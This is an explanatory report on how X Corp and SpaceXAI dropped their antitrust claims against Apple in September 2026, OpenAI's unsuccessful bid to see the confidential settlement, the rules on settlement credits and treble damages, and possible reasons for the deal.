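The News International was right about the settlement, but it had no better evidence than anyone else. Its article went online at 9:49 a.m. Fort Worth time and repeated Reuters' statement that the filing did not say whether there was a settlement, but a few paragraphs later it referred to "the sudden settlement". It also reported that lawyers had yet to disclose the "formal financial terms", which assumed there were some. It described the federal case as finished, although it had just reported that the claims against OpenAI would continue.

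Kitson's article came out on the morning of 15 September. He wrote that the dispute with Apple "has been settled", by which he may have meant only that it was over.

Firmer evidence of a deal had appeared by then. Shortly after 5 p.m. Fort Worth time on 14 September, Katz reported that OpenAI was seeking access to the companies' "undisclosed agreement". That gave reporters some basis for writing "settle". On 15 September, OpenAI filed an emergency motion for the details of a settlement, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

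Qureshi's "free pass" is harder to judge. He may have meant only that Apple no longer had to defend itself in court, which was true. If he meant that Apple had given nothing in return, his article didn't support that. He wrote that the companies had not specified whether any money changed hands, or whether Apple had made concessions about how it treats rival AI models on the iPhone. "Walk away" has the same weakness, because it usually implies that the plaintiff left without a payment or a promise.

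The mistake about OpenAI on 凤凰网 may have come from Reuters' wording. The site took its article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, which cited Reuters. In its longer version, Reuters wrote that the companies had moved to dismiss "the claims in a lawsuit they brought against Apple and OpenAI". A translator or hurried reader could easily take this to mean that the claims against both defendants were being dropped. Further down, the Chinese article correctly described a request to withdraw the claims against Apple and reported that Pittman had approved it.

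That detail helps resolve a later contradiction. AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026), published on 16 September, treats the dismissal as a request that Pittman was still making Musk explain. But Katz and 凤凰网 had both reported on the evening of 14 September that Pittman had granted it. AppleInsider seems to have mistaken a different order for a demand that Musk explain the dismissal. According to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*, Pittman ordered Musk's companies and Apple to show him their settlement because OpenAI had demanded to read it. Apple was already out of the case by then.

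## OpenAI's request to see the settlement, and the case since

Within a day of Apple's dismissal from the case, OpenAI asked the court for the details of Apple's deal with Musk's companies. Judge Pittman ordered the parties to show him the agreement but did not let OpenAI see it. The dispute confirmed that a settlement existed, though its terms are still secret.

### From the emergency motion to the refusal

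OpenAI filed an emergency motion on Tuesday 15 September, seeking details of a settlement that Law360 said SpaceXAI had "inked this week" with Apple. If that wording is exact, the plaintiffs told the court about the outcome almost as soon as they signed.

An emergency motion asks a judge to decide faster than usual. In this court, the other side normally has 21 days to respond to a motion, and the party that filed it then has 14 days to reply. Under that timetable, the last brief would have been due on 20 October, one day after the start of the docket on which Pittman had originally placed the trial.

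OpenAI had not read the agreement, so it could argue only that the terms might undermine the antitrust allegations SpaceXAI was still pursuing against it.

Pittman acted by the following afternoon. *Judge scrutinizes Musk's move to drop Apple from antitrust lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) reported on 16 September that the judge wanted details of any agreement that might have led Musk's companies to drop their claims. This was probably the order to show Pittman the settlement. According to Law360, that order was for in-camera review, in which a judge reads a document privately.

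The judge then turned OpenAI down, probably on Thursday 17 September. The court found that the settlement was not relevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reported the refusal on 18 September. MacDailyNews' *Judge blocks OpenAI from seeing Apple's confidential settlement* (2026) came out on 21 September, which can make the ruling look more recent than it was.

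The filing of 14 September had left open whether the plaintiffs had simply dropped their claims against Apple. These orders showed that they had not, because there was a written agreement for the judge to read. But the orders did not reveal what, if anything, Apple had given in return. The finding that the agreement was irrelevant is only weak evidence about its terms, including any deal over Grok.

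### How the terms might have helped OpenAI

The settlement could have weakened the remaining claims. If Apple had promised to open the iPhone's software to more chatbots, OpenAI could have argued that its own deal no longer shut anyone out and that the plaintiffs did not need an injunction. If the plaintiffs had accepted in writing that the ChatGPT deal was not exclusive, they would have contradicted the core of their case.

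OpenAI also had reason to check whom the plaintiffs had released. In a release, a plaintiff gives up its claims, and lawyers sometimes word it broadly enough to cover people who did not sign the settlement. In *Zenith Radio v. Hazeltine Research* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that releasing one alleged antitrust conspirator frees the others only if the parties to the release intended that. Musk's companies had said they would keep suing OpenAI, so they are unlikely to have released it intentionally.

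OpenAI could not have used the settlement simply to argue to a jury that the claims were weak. Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars using a settlement to prove or disprove a disputed claim, or to show how much it is worth. Companies settle for many reasons, and fewer would settle if a jury could treat a settlement as an admission.

The same rule does allow a settlement to be used as evidence that a witness is biased. Apple's executives know why Apple chose ChatGPT and whether it meant to keep other chatbots out. Antitrust settlements often require a defendant that settles to help the plaintiffs against the remaining defendants, for example by supplying witnesses. If Apple had agreed to that, OpenAI would have wanted the jury to know. But discovery had been due to end on 31 July, so any Apple executives who testified before then did so while Apple was still a defendant. OpenAI could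 compare anything they said later with that testimony.

### Why Apple's payment matters to OpenAI

X Corp. and xAI opened their complaint by calling the case "a tale of two monopolists joining forces". Antitrust conspirators are jointly and severally liable, so a plaintiff can collect all the damages from any one of them, including whichever defendant stays in the case. A plaintiff can also sue one conspirator without the other, so Apple's departure did not defeat the conspiracy claims.

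OpenAI also could not make Apple pay a share later. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a case about alleged price-fixing among concrete companies, the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law gives a losing defendant no right to recover part of the damages from its fellow conspirators. If a jury found that Apple and OpenAI had conspired, OpenAI could therefore owe all of the damages from the conspiracy, even if the jury thought Apple was more to blame.

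OpenAI's main relief would be a settlement credit, which reduces a remaining defendant's damages by the amount a settling defendant has already paid. The credit is meant to stop plaintiffs from collecting twice for the same harm.

Federal antitrust law triples the damages that a jury finds, so it matters a great deal whether the court deducts the settlement before or after tripling. Federal appeals courts have deducted settlements after tripling, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Flintkote v. Lysfjord* (1957) and the Fourth Circuit did in *Burlington Industries v. Milliken* (1982). Those rulings don't bind a federal court in Texas, but it would very probably do the same.

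Suppose that a jury found $1 billion in damages and that Apple had already paid $300 million. Both figures are invented.

| | Deduct after tripling | Deduct before tripling |
|---|---|---|
| Damages the jury finds | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Calculation | $3 billion − $300 million | 3 × ($1 billion − $300 million) |
| OpenAI owes | $2.7 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Plaintiffs receive from both companies | $3 billion | $2.4 billion |

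If the court deducted the settlement before tripling the damages, every dollar from Apple would reduce what OpenAI owes by three dollars. The plaintiffs would receive $600 million less than if they had never settled, which would discourage plaintiffs from settling with one defendant at a time. If the court deducted it after tripling, the plaintiffs would receive $3 billion whether or not they had settled, and Apple's payment would reduce what OpenAI owes dollar for dollar.

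Under the usual rule, a small settlement with Apple would only slightly reduce what OpenAI might owe. If Apple had paid nothing, OpenAI would owe the full $3 billion in this example. A defendant in that position has a strong reason to settle too, even if it thinks it will probably win.

The real calculation could be harder. The credit covers only payments for harm that the remaining defendant is also liable for. Apple also faced two smartphone claims that did not involve OpenAI, and complaints about its App Store, so the plaintiffs could argue that part of any payment was for those. If Apple had given them something other than money, such as better treatment of their apps, the parties would also have to argue about its value. The example fits the federal claims best, since the Texas antitrust act triples damages only for wilful or flagrant violations.

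### Was the refusal reasonable?

The credit would be deducted from damages, so it matters only if OpenAI loses and a jury awards them. A judge can look at the settlement again then, so a finding that the agreement was irrelevant in September would not necessarily stop OpenAI from claiming a credit later.

Possible witness bias is a better reason for early access, because a lawyer needs to know about it before questioning the witness. The chance that the terms contradict the plaintiffs' case is another. A judge who reads an agreement alone may also miss something that a defendant's lawyers would notice at once. But Pittman knew the case well, and he would have had little to miss if the agreement contained only a payment, a release and a confidentiality clause.

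Confidentiality alone is usually a weak reason to withhold a relevant document, since a court can restrict who reads it. But the companies had practical reasons to want secrecy. The amount of any payment would have shown OpenAI how much the plaintiffs were willing to accept, which would have helped it negotiate with them. Apple was also suing OpenAI over trade secrets in California and had little reason to share its private contracts.

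OpenAI normally could not appeal such a ruling until the case ended, and it would then have to show that the refusal had affected the result.

### The claims against OpenAI without Apple

Apple remained out of the case after the ruling. Pittman had dismissed the claims against it with prejudice on 14 September. A judge can usually revise an order that removes only one of several defendants until the whole case ends, but OpenAI had asked only for information about the settlement.

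Eight of the original ten claims remained against the three OpenAI companies the plaintiffs had sued. The plaintiffs could still seek the damages described above, but Apple's departure limited what an injunction could achieve. An injunction binds the defendants in a case and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey it. Pittman could forbid OpenAI to enforce an exclusive deal, for example, but in a case against OpenAI alone he could hardly order Apple to build Grok into the iPhone. The plaintiffs would have to get that from Apple in the settlement or some other way.

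OpenAI also lost a co-defendant that shared its interest in showing that the ChatGPT deal was lawful. Apple would probably have brought executives to Fort Worth to defend its decision. A federal court generally cannot force witnesses who live and work in California to attend a trial in Texas, so OpenAI might have to rely on recordings or transcripts of their earlier testimony, which jurors may find less convincing than live testimony.

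On the other hand, OpenAI could now put more of the responsibility on Apple, which decides what goes into the iPhone's software. OpenAI could argue that it merely accepted a place there and had no power to keep Grok out. That would be a reasonable answer to the claim that it conspired to exclude competitors, but a weaker one if the contract or the negotiations showed that OpenAI had asked for exclusivity.

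Even on the original schedule, the trial could have started as late as mid-November, because a court may call a case at any time during a four-week docket like the one MLex reported. The later extension of discovery may have delayed the trial further. Pittman could also have ended some or all of the claims at summary judgment. It is unclear whether a trial had begun by early December 2026, or whether any of the eight claims against OpenAI had been decided.

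## Explanations of the motive, who voiced them and how they hold up

Neither Apple nor Musk's companies are known to have given a public reason for ending the claims. Journalists offered little more than hints. One German article asked whether Apple would now bring Grok to the iPhone. Other reports noted that Apple had just launched a new Siri, and some raised the possibility of a payment or other concessions.

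### What the parties said

X Corp and SpaceXAI told the court only that they had "resolved" their claims, and no later explanation from Musk, his companies or Apple had become widely known by early December 2026. Musk posts on X so often that reporters could have missed a passing remark, but they would probably have noticed a clear explanation.

Companies that sign a confidential settlement often promise not to discuss it, so their silence is consistent with almost any terms. Apple's published accounts also might not reveal a payment. Apple made a profit of about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year. A payment of $1 billion, roughly what the plaintiffs had demanded, would be less than 1 percent of that, so Apple could probably leave it out.

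### What journalists suggested

On the morning of 15 September, Küfner (2026) still asked in *Apple*, an article for the German stock-market magazine Der Aktionär, whether Musk and Apple had reached an agreement. *Apple-Aktie* (2026), on the financial site FinanzNachrichten.de, assumed they had settled and asked in its headline whether Grok was coming now. Its summary called the settlement surprising and said nobody outside the companies knew whether they had discussed integrating Grok.

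The German news agency dpa wrote, in a report that ran as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Musk lässt Wettbewerbsklage gegen Apple fallen*, that Apple had introduced an improved Siri in the United States shortly before Musk's climbdown became known. Kitson noted the same timing later that day and found it interesting, but neither he nor dpa called the new Siri the reason. The two articles are probably not independent, since they cover much the same points and Kitson credited his to another outlet, Business AM. Both also mentioned Musk's long feud with Altman, but only as background to his disputes with OpenAI.

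| Possible explanation | Who raised it | Grounds | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place for Grok on the iPhone | *Apple-Aktie*, as a question | The settlement itself | No known announcement; the judge found the settlement irrelevant to the claims against OpenAI |
| The launch of the new Siri | dpa and Kitson, as a coincidence | The dates | The request to dismiss came first, and Google's part in Siri was old news |
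| A payment or other concessions | Qureshi, as an open question; The News International, which assumed financial terms | None | None, but nothing confirms it either |

### A place for Grok

Apple had told the court in 2025 that it intended to add other chatbots, so it could have promised to include Grok without contradicting its defence, but it might also have added Grok without a settlement. It is unclear whether Grok had gained any integration on Apple devices by early December 2026. The Grok app is not evidence of a promise, because iPhone owners could already use it before the lawsuit. Siri passing questions to Grok, as it does to ChatGPT, would be better evidence, though it would prove little if Apple offered every chatbot maker the same terms. An arrangement for Grok alone, soon after September, would be much stronger evidence.

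European regulators had not forced Apple to act by the time of the settlement. According to Constantin, commercial broadcasters asked the European Commission in March 2026 to bring assistants including Siri under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission published its first review of the law on 28 April and saw no need to amend it.

A place in Siri may also be worth less than the plaintiffs had alleged. OpenAI complained in a filing in the Texas case that ChatGPT had done far worse than expected as an extension in Siri, according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026), published on 24 September. OpenAI had an interest in telling the court this, because a feature that few people use can hardly shut out competitors. But its dissatisfaction predated the filing, as AppleInsider noted that OpenAI was already known to have considered suing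 Apple over the deal.

The filing became news after the settlement, so it could not have influenced the terms. But X Corp and SpaceXAI may have known about the problem earlier from the weekly integration reports Apple had to hand over in discovery. If those reports showed low use, a similar integration for Grok would have seemed too little to justify giving up the claims permanently.

### What the judge's finding suggests about Grok

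Pittman found that the settlement was irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, which is some evidence that it did not include a promise to integrate Grok. This is an inference, because he did not make the terms public.

A private plaintiff seeking an injunction under federal antitrust law has to show that it faces a threat of further harm. A promise from Apple to integrate Grok would have weakened that part of the case, so a judge who had just read one would have had good reason to call it relevant.

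Pittman could still have decided otherwise. The damages claims are about what Grok has already lost, and a promise made in September 2026 would not change whether the ChatGPT deal had shut Grok out before then. He may also have thought OpenAI did not need to read the contract, since anyone with an iPhone would notice if Apple added Grok.

The finding fits better with a promise about the App Store, though no outlet is known to have reported one. The concessions Qureshi thought possible could include faster reviews of Grok's updates or a better chance of being featured. These would address complaints about Apple's own conduct, and OpenAI would have had a harder time using such a promise in its defence.

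### The new Siri

dpa seems to have had the order of events wrong. News of the request to dismiss the claims was online before 10 a.m. in Fort Worth on 14 September. iPhone in Canada, the site that published Qureshi's article, reported the release of iOS 27, the iPhone software with the new Siri, at about 12:15 p.m. Fort Worth time. The launch therefore came at least two hours after the news about the lawsuit. This does not rule out a connection, because Apple normally announces the release date of its yearly iPhone software some days ahead, and both sides would have known it was coming.

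The content of the launch does little to explain the decision either. Both dpa and Kitson reported that Apple developed the new Siri itself and used Google's Gemini for some functions. The plaintiffs had known about Apple's agreement with Google since May at the latest, yet they continued their suit against Apple for another four months. Adding Gemini also didn't resolve their main complaint, because Grok was still not included.

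The shared date is weak evidence. Discovery had just ended and a trial was possibly weeks away, and a settlement at almost any time that autumn would have fallen close to an important date for one of the companies.

### A payment

Nobody has reported an amount or confirmed that Apple paid anything. The best evidence for a payment is indirect. The dismissal with prejudice suggests that X Corp and SpaceXAI got something in return, though not necessarily money. Judge Pittman's finding that the settlement was irrelevant doesn't show whether Apple paid or how much, because a settlement credit would matter only if OpenAI lost.
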